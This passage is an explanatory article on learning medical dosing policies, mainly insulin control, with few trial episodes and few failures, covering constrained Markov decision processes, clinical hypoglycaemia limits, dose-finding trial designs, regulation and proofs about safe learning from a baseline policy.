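# Reinforcement learning for medical control with few exploratory episodes and few failures

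## How a treatment can be learned by trial, and where the trials take place

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions, gets a numerical score after each one, and changes how it decides so that the total score goes up. In medicine it suits treatments that need continual adjustment, such as insulin in diabetes, the anaesthetic during an operation or the pressure of a ventilator. The program learns by trial and error, so if it starts with no information about what a dose does, it will choose some wrong doses, and if it learns on patients, they will receive those doses. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, gives this as the reason most healthcare work in the field uses records of past care instead. Researchers who want to train programs on patients need methods that take few trial runs and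 do little harm in those runs.

### The control loop, with insulin as the example

Type 1 diabetes stops the body from making insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so people with the disease have to take it by injection or through a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which causes chronic complications over the years, while too much makes glucose fall too low, sometimes quickly, and can lead to coma or death.

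Many people with type 1 diabetes already use automated insulin delivery, in which a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it, though the user still has to announce meals. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2024) describes automated delivery as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes. Most of the commercial systems it compares use conventional control engineering, and several adapt some settings to the wearer. In the large user datasets it collects, people spend between 64% and 73% of the time with glucose at 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), known as time in range. A learning algorithm therefore has to compete with a treatment that already works fairly well.

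*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) treats insulin dosing as a reinforcement learning problem. Every five minutes the controller receives a *state*, the information it uses to decide, which here is the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. It then takes an *action*, the size of the next dose, and receives a *reward*, which here is the negative of a risk score. The risk score is the same at 70 and 280 mg/dL, so a small drop below the healthy range lowers the reward about as much as a large rise above it. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, and learning means changing the policy to make the sum of rewards as high as possible.

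The state has to include past insulin because the standard mathematics assumes that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. A glucose reading of 120 mg/dL is comfortable when no insulin is acting, but it may be the start of a dangerous fall when four units are still acting.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an *episode* as a run of the task that begins in some initial state and stops after a fixed number of decisions. For insulin, a day is a natural choice, which gives 288 decisions at one every five minutes. Episode length varies between papers, though. Fox and colleagues train in blocks of 20 days and test in runs of 10, so episode counts from different studies are comparable only after conversion to days.

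The loop can also run more slowly. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make one decision per meal and start from the formula in ordinary dose calculators:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ sensitivity − insulin still active

Suppose a person who needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate eats a meal containing 60 grams. Their glucose is 200 against a target of 110, one unit lowers it by 45, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. The standard calculator gives 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. The policy of Zhu and colleagues adjusts this calculation with three multipliers between 0.2 and 2, one for each term, and multipliers of 1 reproduce the standard dose. This is a sensible way to keep trials near known practice, but the limits are loose. Here they allow a dose of up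 to 15.8 units, more than double what the calculator gives.

Their reward adds 0.5 for each glucose reading in range, subtracts 0.8 for a reading moderately above it and 1.5 for one moderately below, and averages these scores over up to five hours after the meal. In one comparison, a dose that kept glucose in range 58.3% of the time earned a lower reward than a dose that kept it in range 53.3% of the time, because the first dose caused more low readings.

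The same loop applies outside diabetes. *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* (Ribba, 2023) gives an example from anaesthesia, in which the action is whether to give the drug propofol and the reward rises as a brain-activity index approaches its target. With a choice every five seconds, there are more than 16 million possible dosing sequences in two minutes. The program cannot try them all, so it has to generalise from a few.

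### Why a single dose is hard to judge

Rapid-acting insulin works slowly compared with the decisions around it. According to the US CDC, it starts working about 15 minutes after injection, peaks at about an hour and lasts two to four hours. The table in the Merck Manuals' *Onset, Peak, and Duration of Action of Human Insulin Preparations* lists a duration of up to five hours. Even the fastest product takes 40 to 45 minutes to reach its highest level in the blood, and reaches its greatest effect on the body's use of glucose only after 90 to 120 minutes, according to *Nano-Amounts of Glucagon Premixed With Fast-Acting Insulin Lispro* (Dirnena-Fusini, Riaz and colleagues, 2025). The cause is slow absorption from the tissue under the skin. Human insulin has a half-life of about six minutes when given into a vein and about three hours when given under the skin, according to the review *Vasodilatory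 effects of glucagon*.

A controller that acts every five minutes makes 18 to 24 more decisions before an insulin dose has its full effect. If glucose drops in the middle of the afternoon, dozens of earlier doses and lunch may all have contributed. Glucose is often still high an hour after a meal, so a second dose can look justified then but push glucose too low hours later. Dirnena-Fusini and colleagues note that late lows after meals become more common and more severe with more aggressive treatment.

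Designers handle part of the problem by including "insulin on board", an estimate of how much earlier insulin is still active, in the state. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses insulin dosing as a test task, in which a dose loses a quarter of its original size every hour for four hours. One unit from an hour ago and two units from three hours ago count as 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 units. This is only a rule of thumb because, as the CDC notes, the speed of absorption and the duration differ from person to person.

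People also differ in how much insulin they need. *The high hourly overnight variability of insulin requirements* (Castagna, Lepore and colleagues, 2025) followed 55 adults on automated delivery for 14 nights each. Overnight need ranged sevenfold between people, from 0.04 to 0.28 units per kilogram of body weight. Within each person, the need at a given hour varied from night to night by more than 63% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean), although nobody was eating or exercising. The study measured need as the insulin the pump delivered, so some of the variation may come from the pump's algorithm. *Coming of age*, an earlier review of the artificial pancreas, reports lower average variation, about 30% overnight and 20% in waking hours, but also reports that need can range from a third of the planned dose to three times it. Need probably varies more for single hours than for whole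 nights, which would explain part of the difference.

For a learning program, this means that a good dose for one person can be bad for another, and that a single good or bad day is weak evidence about the dose before it.

### Records, simulators and patients

A program can learn from three sources of experience. In *offline learning*, it learns from records of past care. In *simulator training*, it doses virtual patients, which are sets of equations. In *online learning*, it updates its policy from the results of its own actions on the real system, which in medicine is a patient. *Exploration*, which means trying actions whose effects are uncertain, is possible in a simulator and on patients but not with a fixed set of records.

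| | Hospital records | Simulator | Live patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the failures during learning | Nobody new; the outcomes already happened under clinicians' decisions | Nobody | The patients under treatment |
| Can the task be reset and repeated? | No; each case happened once | Yes; same virtual patient, same meal, different dose | No; the next day starts from wherever the last one ended |
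| How many episodes are affordable? | As many as staff recorded, with no way to order more | Thousands or more; computing time is the limit | Few; risk, time and patience are the limits |
| Can untried actions be tested? | No; their effects remain guesses | Yes, but the answer is only as good as the equations | Yes, at the patient's risk |

Most reinforcement learning research takes place in simulators. Gazi and colleagues cite a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo. It did all its learning in simulation, where thousands of crashes did no harm, and then raced as a *fixed policy*, one that no longer changes once it is in use. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, observe that the usual algorithms try whatever decisions they rate as suitable, and that the worst results tend to come early, when the program has little information.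 Such results are harmless in a simulator but may be serious when people are part of the environment.

When an algorithm learns on patients, each training episode is also a day of someone's treatment. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) notes that real systems in general have no separate training environment, so the program has to perform reasonably well and act safely throughout learning. Apart from the risk of injury, Gazi and colleagues point out that people stop using a system they find burdensome, which also ends the data collection.

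The number of episodes matters a great deal. Fox and colleagues needed 16.5 years of simulated data per virtual patient to train a policy from scratch. The insulin test in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* ran for 2,000 episodes per learning trial. If each episode stood for a day, training on a real patient would take about five and a half years. A simulator can easily produce either amount of data.

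Learning from records avoids the risk to patients during learning, but the program can learn only from what clinicians happened to do. Estimating a policy's value requires cases in which somebody took the actions the policy would take, a condition that Jiang and Xie call coverage. Without coverage, the program extrapolates, often too optimistically. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a program that might recommend very high airway pressures, which can injure the lungs, because a few patients in narrow, biased data received them and survived. The failures would then happen to the first patients treated with the finished policy instead of to patients during learning. Learning in an inaccurate simulator carries the same danger.

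For this reason, training in simulation is often combined with learning on the patient. Zhu and colleagues train a general policy on an average virtual patient, then propose to adjust it to each person using a short period of that person's data, under safety limits. Some learning still takes place on the patient, but much less.

### Few episodes and few failures are different goals

*Sample efficiency* is how few episodes a method needs to reach a given quality of control. A *failure* is an event the designers have declared unacceptable, such as glucose falling below a set level, and an *unsafe episode* is one in which the safety limit is broken. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend measuring sample efficiency and safety separately, the first as the smallest amount of data that brings performance above a chosen threshold and the second as a running count of violations of each safety rule.

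A method that learns from fewer trials can still cause more failures. In an invented example, two methods must each find the right insulin settings for a new patient, and a day counts as unsafe if glucose falls below 54 mg/dL at any point. Method A may change the dose by up to 40% from one day to the next, and it finds good settings in 30 days, 6 of them unsafe. Method B never moves more than 5% away from a dose that has gone well, and it takes 90 days, 2 of them unsafe. A is three times as sample-efficient as B but causes three times as many unsafe days.

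Method B's caution makes it slow because a small change in dose has a small effect, and day-to-day variation of the size that Castagna and colleagues measured easily hides it. As a rough guide, halving the change means averaging over four times as many days to detect its effect. B also leaves the patient on mediocre settings for two extra months, a harm not included in the count of unsafe days. Which method is better depends on what an unsafe day does to the patient. A is defensible if an unsafe day means shakiness treated with a glass of juice, but saving 60 days hardly seems to justify four more unsafe days if each means a seizure.

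In simulation, Fox and colleagues found that adjusting a policy trained on one virtual patient to another improved typical glucose control but made rare catastrophic failures more common. The adjustment took a little over two years of data, compared with 16.5 years for training from scratch. They counted a 10-day run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. The transferred policy had no such failures before adjustment. Its failure rate was 0.5% after 100 days of data from the new patient and eventually settled at 0.22%. Policies trained from scratch all had failure rates above 17% for roughly the first 1,000 days of training. These rates come from separate test runs of the policy at each stage. The virtual patients never eat something sweet when they feel low, so the absolute rates are too pessimistic for real life, and the direction of the change is more useful.

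### A reward to maximise and a limit to respect

The simplest way to discourage failures is to subtract points for them. Fox and colleagues had to do this because their reward was always negative and a run ended when glucose reached an extreme level, so a policy could get the best total by reaching that level as early as possible. They subtracted 100,000 points each time a run ended this way. In a test on six virtual patients, the penalty reduced catastrophic failures from 4.2% to 0.2%.

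But a program that maximises total reward will incur a penalty whenever doing so brings enough reward to outweigh it. Zhao therefore warns against expressing firm clinical prohibitions only as large negative rewards. It is also hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Few doctors could say how many points to deduct for a severe low, but many could say how often they would tolerate one.

The standard model for stating the problem in that second way is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It keeps the reward and adds a separate safety cost with a limit of its own. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under the limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out for episodes of fixed length, and in one line it reads:

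maximise over π: E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]  subject to  E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, T the number of decisions in an episode, r the reward and c the cost at each step, d the limit, and E the average over everything random, such as meals and sensor errors. For insulin, c could be 1 for every five-minute reading below 70 mg/dL and 0 otherwise. A limit of d = 3 would allow an average of 15 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL. That is about 1% of the time, close to what users of several commercial systems in Boughton and Hovorka's review already experience.

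*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) explains that algorithms commonly solve such a problem by penalizing cost and adjusting the size of the penalty as they learn. The penalty rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy is below it, so the designer chooses the limit and the algorithm finds the size of the penalty. The problem has a solution only if at least one policy meets the limit. In insulin dosing, existing care can often be such a policy.

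Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that left a patient below 70 for one entire day in every hundred, and at no other time, would meet it with an average of 2.88 low readings a day. Zhao doubts that expected-cost limits are enough where a rare violation is severe, and stricter versions exist that apply to every step.

A second gap matters more for learning on patients. The limit defines which policies are acceptable, but whether a policy meets it depends on how the patient's body responds, which the program has yet to learn. Some of the algorithms that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues survey break the limit repeatedly during training and meet it only afterward. That is good enough if the policy is trained in a simulator and then used unchanged, but if it is trained on patients, some of the treatment they receive during training is unsafe.

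## What counts as a failure and how many are accepted

Designers of learning algorithms can borrow limits on harm that doctors already use. Diabetes specialists have agreed on how much time a person may spend with low glucose, and before giving a new drug to anyone, cancer researchers decide what share of patients it may make seriously ill. Designers first have to turn these limits into formulas, and the choice of formula determines which harms the algorithm avoids.

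### Low glucose and severe hypoglycaemia

The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) sorts hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) into three levels. Level 1 is a reading from 54 to 69 mg/dL. Level 2 is any reading under 54 mg/dL, the level at which symptoms of too little glucose in the brain begin. Level 3, or severe hypoglycaemia, is an event in which a person's mental or physical state changes so much that they need someone else's help, whatever the glucose reading.

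A glucose sensor cannot detect level 3 (severe) events. Someone found confused at 60 mg/dL has had a severe event, while someone who reaches 45 and drinks juice unaided has not. An algorithm can count level 1 and level 2 readings, but a person has to report severe events.

For most adults who wear a sensor, the Association recommends less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54. For older adults it recommends less than 1% below 70. These goals follow an international consensus reported in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019), which also gives the limits for most adults as less than an hour a day below 70 and less than 15 minutes a day below 54. Doctors judge the goals on about 14 days of readings, though people whose glucose varies a lot may need four weeks. The first priority in the consensus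 is to reduce time below range to its target, and the second is to improve time in range. A constrained Markov decision process has the same structure, since it maximises a reward while keeping within a limit.

The numbers are partly conventional. Battelino and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had run long-term trials showing how sensor measures predict later health, and they chose the type 1 targets partly because automated insulin delivery could reach them. Some evidence supports the thresholds of 70 and 54, since a reanalysis of a large diabetes trial linked glucose below each of them to a higher risk of severe hypoglycaemia.

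Hospitals use other limits. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* compares the glucose values at which hospital staff must urgently notify a doctor. Of 73 hospitals that listed a low limit for adults, 51 set it below 54 mg/dL and 18 set it at 45 or lower. Reinforcement learning studies can use more extreme limits, such as the 5 mg/dL that Fox and colleagues used for catastrophic failures. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the limit used to calculate it.

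The Association also says that a single episode of level 2 or level 3 hypoglycaemia should prompt a review of the treatment plan, even if the patient meets the 14-day goals.

### Accepting a rate of harm in advance

Phase I trials are usually the first tests of a new drug in people, and in cancer their main purpose is to find a dose. Before the trial, researchers decide which side effects would make a dose too high, called dose-limiting toxicities, and what share of patients they will accept having one. The target is commonly between 20% and 33%. Researchers accept such a high rate because the patients usually have advanced cancer and few other options, and because they have long assumed that a more toxic dose also kills more of the tumour. The same rate of severe hypoglycaemia would be unacceptable in an insulin study, where the participants already have a treatment that works.

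The traditional procedure, the 3+3 design, treats three patients at a time. If none has a toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If one has a toxicity, three more get the same dose, and if two or more have one, the dose is too high. The continual reassessment method, which John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed in 1990, uses the results from all patients so far to estimate the toxicity of every dose, then gives the next patients the dose whose estimate is closest to the target.

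Suppose there are four doses and the target is 25%. The researchers' initial guesses for the toxicity rates are 4%, 9%, 25% and 49%. Because the guesses may be wrong, they assume that

true rate = guess^a

where a is a single unknown number for the whole drug. If a = 1, the guesses are right. If a = 0.5, the drug is more toxic than they thought, with rates of 20%, 30%, 50% and 70%. If a = 2, it is milder, with rates of about 0.2%, 0.8%, 6% and 24%. They give a = 1 a probability of one half and the other two values a quarter each. Real trials use a continuous range of values, but the calculation works in the same way.

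Three patients now receive dose 2, and one has a dose-limiting toxicity. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is proportional to p(1 − p)², which is 0.147 for a = 0.5, 0.075 for a = 1 and 0.008 for a = 2. Multiplying each number by the starting probability of that value of a, then rescaling so that the three sum to 1, gives new probabilities of 48%, 49% and 3%. The estimated toxicity of each dose is the average of its three possible rates, weighted by these probabilities.

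| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before any patient | 7% | 12% | 27% | 48% |
| After 1 toxicity in 3 patients at dose 2 | 12% | 19% | 37% | 58% |
| After 0 toxicities in 3 patients at dose 2 | 5% | 9% | 22% | 43% |

With one toxicity, the estimate for dose 2 is closest to 25%, so the next patients also receive that dose. With no toxicities, the estimate for dose 3 is closest, so the trial moves up to it.

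The rule uses the best single estimate and ignores its uncertainty. After the one toxicity, there is a 48% chance that dose 2 has a true rate of 30%, which is above the target. A variant called escalation with overdose control caps the chance of giving too high a dose, often at 25%. With that cap, the same data would lead to the next patients getting dose 1 instead, whose rate is at most 20% in this example.

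The continual reassessment method is a simple form of online learning. It typically needs only a few dozen patients because it assumes a curve relating dose to toxicity with only one unknown parameter. A result at dose 2 therefore changes the estimate for dose 4, even if no patient has taken dose 4. That estimate can be wrong if the assumed curve is wrong, so investigators usually prohibit skipping doses during escalation. The trial plan also accepts some failures, since a trial that treats 30 patients at the target toxicity rate should expect seven or eight dose-limiting toxicities.

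### Stopping rules, consent and genuine uncertainty

Researchers also decide in advance how much harm will pause or end a trial. Suppose they regard a 5% rate of some serious event as acceptable and will pause if 4 or more of the first 20 patients have one. If the true rate is 5%, 1.6% of trials will pause by chance. If the true rate is 20%, 59% will pause, so about four in ten will continue despite a fourfold increase in harm. A limit of 3 events would pause more trials of harmful treatments, but also more trials of acceptable ones. Checking repeatedly during a trial raises the number of false alarms, so statisticians adjust the limits to compensate.

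In large trials, an independent data and safety monitoring board reviews the results while the investigators remain unaware of them. The ACCORD trial tested very tight glucose control in people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. In 2008 its sponsors ended the tight-control treatment 17 months early on the advice of its safety board, after 257 deaths in that group and 203 in the similar-sized standard group. The board could act on the deaths without an explanation for them. Severe hypoglycaemia was associated with higher mortality in both groups, but the American Diabetes Association describes the relationship between low glucose, treatment intensity and death as far from straightforward.

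An algorithm that learns during a trial also needs quicker checks, because it can change the treatment between board meetings. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes limits on the number of prompts, fallback methods and daily checks by staff in the Oralytics trial of toothbrushing prompts.

Participants have to consent to the risks. In an ordinary drug trial, they can be told which treatments are possible and what is known about each. With a learning algorithm, the dose on day 40 depends on what happened on the previous 39 days, so nobody can list the doses in advance. Participants consent to a procedure instead, and an honest consent form has to give the largest and smallest doses the algorithm may choose, how fast it may change them and who can switch it off. Many patients with sepsis are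 too ill to consent, and patients under general anaesthesia cannot withdraw.

Research ethics also requires equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that this uncertainty should exist among medical experts as a group, so a doctor who favours one treatment may still enrol patients in a trial. For a learning algorithm, the same test can apply to each action. Trying 5 or 6 units of insulin for a meal is acceptable if competent clinicians would disagree about which is right for this patient. Trying 15 units fails the test, however much the algorithm would learn, because clinicians already know roughly what would happen. Trella and colleagues say that in trials of treatments with possible side effects, such as drugs, the participant's current state restricts which actions are available.

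### Four ways to write a limit

Reinforcement learning researchers write safety limits in four main forms, and the number of episodes needed in theory depends on the form. As before, c is the safety cost of a reading (1 if it is too low, otherwise 0), d is the limit and E is the average. K is the number of days of learning, and δ is an allowed probability.

An example shows the difference. A patient spends two weeks with a learning algorithm. On 13 of the days there are 4 readings below 70 mg/dL. On the remaining night the sensor, which reads every five minutes, gives these values from 3:00 to 3:55:

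72, 68, 63, 58, 53, 51, 52, 57, 62, 66, 69, 74

Ten of the day's 288 readings are below 70 and three are below 54. Glucose stays in range for the rest of that day. A 4% limit would be 11.5 readings.

| Limit | Formula | Setting in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all learning | E[sum of c over all days] ÷ K ≤ d | Average of at most 11.5 readings a day below 70 | Pass: the average is 4.4 |
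| Per episode | E[sum of c on one day] ≤ d, for every day | At most 11.5 readings below 70 on each day | Pass: the count is 10 |
| Every step | c = 0 at every reading | No reading below 54 | Fail: 3 readings |
| Probability of any violation | P(c = 1 at any reading) ≤ δ | At most a 5% chance of any reading below 54 in two weeks | A violation occurred, but its probability is unknown |

If the low had lasted twice as long, with 20 readings below 70, the day would also have failed the episode limit, but the two-week average would still have been only 5.1 readings a day. Some researchers count only the excess on bad days, so that good days cannot cancel it.

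The threshold matters as well as the form of the limit. If the episode limit used the Association's 1% goal for readings below 54, the three readings would be 1.04% of the day, and the same night would narrowly fail.

The average and episode limits apply to expected values, so one day's count is only evidence of whether a policy meets them. A policy with an expected count of 6 will sometimes produce a day with 20. A probability limit is even harder to check from one patient's data, because the data show only whether that patient had a violation.

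The consensus goals for time below range correspond to the average limit, because doctors assess them over two weeks. The target in a phase I trial is closer to an episode limit if each patient counts as an episode, since the method chooses every patient's dose to have an expected toxicity near 25%. Escalation with overdose control uses a probability limit on each choice of dose. The Association's advice to review treatment after a single level 2 event is like a step limit in that every crossing of 54 matters, but a crossing leads to a review and is not forbidden. For severe hypoglycaemia the natural choice is a probability limit with a very small δ, since no doctor would set an allowance of severe events.

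If days are independent, keeping the chance of any unsafe day at 5% requires a daily chance of about 1 in 270 over 14 days of learning, and about 1 in 1,750 over 90 days. A cautious method that learns slowly therefore has to be much safer each day to meet the same limit as one that finishes in two weeks.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that designers can also discount future costs, as many algorithms do with rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute decision, a low reading 12 hours from now counts only 24% as much as the same reading now, so a controller working in the afternoon would give much less weight to lows in the night. The clinical goals have no such discount. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also describe a version of the problem in which the algorithm learns a policy for each possible limit, and users compare how well the policies perform before choosing one. That could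 suit a clinical committee, which may find it easier to compare two finished policies than to name an acceptable number of lows.

All four forms can apply either to what the device does or to what happens in the body, but the device fully controls only its own actions. A pump's software can prevent it from giving more than 6 units at once, but can't guarantee that glucose will stay above 54, because glucose also depends on meals, exercise and how fast the insulin works. The software can only predict whether a step limit on glucose will be met.

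### What a run without failures can prove

Suppose an algorithm treats patients for n days and nobody has a severe event. If the chance of an event on any day is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the largest p reasonably consistent with this result, which is the p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

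After 30 event-free days, the true rate could still be as high as one day in ten. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 patient-days takes about 3,000 days with no events, or about 4,700 days with one event. Severe hypoglycaemia can be rarer than that. In a group with one severe event per ten patient-years, showing that a new algorithm does no worse would take about 11,000 event-free days, or 30 patient-years.

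The rule assumes that days are independent and carry the same risk, but days from one person are not independent because some people are far more prone to severe lows than others. The Association lists recent level 2 or 3 events and impaired awareness of low glucose among the major risk factors. Ten patients followed for 300 days each supply 3,000 days, but if none of them has an event, as many as 26% of all patients could still have one over 300 days. With 100 patients followed for 30 days each, that share falls to about 3%, although the shorter follow-up would miss harms that develop later.

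Testing is harder when the policy keeps learning. If the algorithm updates every week, each version treats each patient for only seven days. Collecting 3,000 days on a single version would take about 430 patients at once, and the next update would restart the count. Researchers can instead test the whole learning procedure, from its first day, on many patients. The result then includes the procedure's worst early days, but it holds only for patients and settings similar to those in the test.

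Small studies have to rely on common, milder events as warnings. If a controller doubles the time patients spend below 70 mg/dL, the increase will be detectable within weeks, long before a difference in severe events could appear. Time below range is a sensible substitute for severe hypoglycaemia because of the link between the two that Battelino and colleagues cite. It works less well for an algorithm that causes few mild lows but an occasional very deep one.

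### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued non-binding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), on devices that adjust treatment automatically from sensor readings, including automated insulin delivery, anaesthesia machines, ventilators and devices that control blood pressure. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider limits on the largest and smallest dose, on how quickly the dose may change and on the total delivered, including treatment to which the body has not yet responded. For insulin, the limit on the total is a limit on insulin on board. For example, a machine that controls oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the share in ordinary air. These are mostly step limits on the device's own actions.

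FDA also recommends clear criteria for starting and ending automatic control, and a fallback mode that takes over when a fault stops the device. For example, if a sensor disconnects, a drug pump could continue at a preset rate while it alerts the user. FDA wants tests under the worst conditions that manufacturers can reasonably foresee, such as sensor noise or a sudden change in how the patient responds to the drug. It notes that people who supervise automatic devices may become less attentive and slower to notice problems. That weakens any safety plan that depends on a nurse or a patient stepping in.

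Many of these tests can run on simulated patients, but the simulation has to be believable. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed models that developers used to test critical-care devices. Developers of blood-pressure controllers often altered an existing model to represent more varied patients, but rarely supplied evidence that the altered model still responded like a real patient.

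The guidance gives little help with learning on patients. FDA says it makes no specific recommendations about machine learning in these devices, and it gives none for clinical studies. It does ask manufacturers to describe how they trained a machine-learning controller and how well the people in the data represent the intended patients. It also advises them to discuss their plans with the agency early.

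Software that changes after approval falls under separate guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety. With a predetermined change control plan, it can ask FDA to approve a set of future changes along with the device. FDA expects the plan to describe the changes, their benefits and risks, and the tests each one must pass. The manufacturer has to set the acceptance criteria in advance. The guidance covers both changes that people make and changes that the software makes by itself, which FDA calls continuous learning.

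The manufacturer will probably have to apply again before using an update that fails to meet the criteria or a significant change outside the plan. The FDA especially encourages makers of high-risk and life-sustaining devices to consult it early.

An algorithm that retrains every few months on data from many patients could fit this system fairly easily, because the manufacturer can test each new version on separate data before releasing it. A controller that adjusts itself to one patient every day is harder to fit, because there would be no separate data from that patient to test each new version on. The manufacturer would probably have to get approval for a range of settings and show that every setting in it is acceptably safe. Ethics committees and regulators separately review exploration in pre-approval clinical trials as research on people.

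In the European Union, class III, the highest risk class under the Medical Device Regulation, includes closed-loop systems whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines treatment. An independent body must assess such a device before sale and approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance. In a clinical study, the anticipated benefits to participants or to public health must justify the foreseeable risks, and the investigators must keep checking that they do. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical devices that need an independent assessment. Under the Act, changes to a learning system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them in advance and documented them at the first assessment, which is close to the American approach. For systems that keep learning after sale, providers must also limit the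 risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

### Whether any exploration on patients is acceptable

Some people would reject exploration on patients altogether. They argue that a doctor's duty is to the person being treated, while an algorithm chooses an exploratory dose partly for what it will learn. If what it learns helps only future patients, the current patient bears a risk for someone else's benefit. Researchers can also learn from simulators and patient records, and ethics committees expect them to do so before exposing anyone to risk. The argument is especially strong where current treatment works fairly well, as in type 1 diabetes.

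The argument is weaker when the patient who takes the risk also benefits. A person with diabetes may use the same controller for years, and so could benefit overall from a few weeks of slightly worse control. An adult with sepsis usually goes through one episode and gets nothing from what the algorithm learns during it. Exploration in sepsis care therefore has to meet the stricter standards for research that benefits others.

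Defenders of exploration also reply that standard care causes harm, and that without experiments nobody finds out how much. After a Belgian trial in 2001 reported fewer deaths when intensive care staff used insulin to keep glucose close to normal, many hospitals adopted the practice. The much larger NICE-SUGAR trial, published in 2009, found that 27.5% of patients under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% under a looser target. Severe hypoglycaemia, defined as glucose of 40 mg/dL or lower, occurred in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% of those under the looser target.

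*Beyond blood glucose targets* found that doctors in French intensive care units still set different glucose targets because they lack strong recommendations, even in units that have a protocol. Tighter targets were associated with more severe hypoglycaemia, which was associated with higher mortality. The study was observational, so sicker patients may explain part of the link with deaths. Treatment in these units already depends on where patients are and who treats them, but this variation provides little reliable evidence because treatments are not assigned at random.

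This reply supports exploration within the range of treatments that competent doctors already use, but not trying doses outside that range, where the relevant uncertainty is absent and the expected harm is greater. It also implies that "no failures" is the wrong standard for a learning algorithm, since existing care does not meet it. A fairer test compares the algorithm's failures during learning with those of current care, under the same definition and in similar patients. The rule of three gives the number of patients that comparison would need for the rarest and worst events.

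## What theory proves about the number of unsafe episodes

Clinical tests measure how often an algorithm failed on the participants, but a mathematical proof can cover every patient who fits its assumptions. Theorists have used proofs to work out how many unsafe episodes are unavoidable during learning. That number depends mostly on how much information the algorithm has about the patient at the start.

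### Two patients and one first dose

Suppose two people with diabetes look the same to an algorithm, with the same weight, glucose readings and medical records. Each needs one daily dose of long-acting insulin. Patient A is safe on any dose from 20 to 30 units, and patient B on any dose from 8 to 14. A dose below a patient's range would leave their glucose dangerously high, and a dose above it would cause a severe low. No dose falls in both ranges, so any first dose is unsafe for at least one of them.

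Choosing the first dose at random does not remove the risk. If the algorithm picks a dose in A's range with probability p, it picks one in B's range with probability at most 1 − p, so one of the two patients faces at least a 50% chance of an unsafe first day. More computation cannot help, because the algorithm can only tell the patients apart after the first dose. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) notes that in constrained Markov decision processes generally, without further assumptions, an algorithm cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

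Doctors rarely face a case this bad. Patients' safe dose ranges usually overlap, so a doctor can start with a low dose that is safe for almost everyone and then raise it. Most patients also have a history of earlier doses. A theorem about safe learning has to state this knowledge as an exact assumption, and its guarantee holds only for patients who meet that assumption.

### Learning from a safe baseline policy

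A *safe baseline policy* is a policy known in advance to stay within the safety limit, such as pump settings that a patient has used for months without trouble. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm given such a policy can learn without ever choosing a policy that breaks the limit, except with a small probability δ that the designer sets.

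They use a constrained Markov decision process with S possible states, A possible actions and H decisions in each episode. The reward and the safety cost of each decision lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm does not know the rewards, the costs or the probabilities of the next state. It does know the baseline policy and its expected cost c₀, which has to be below the limit d. Before each episode, it does the following:

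1. It averages the rewards, costs and next states seen so far for every combination of state, action and time step.
2. It puts an error margin around each average. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it.
3. It adds a multiple of the error margin to each average cost, which gives a pessimistic estimate, and to each average reward, which gives an optimistic one.
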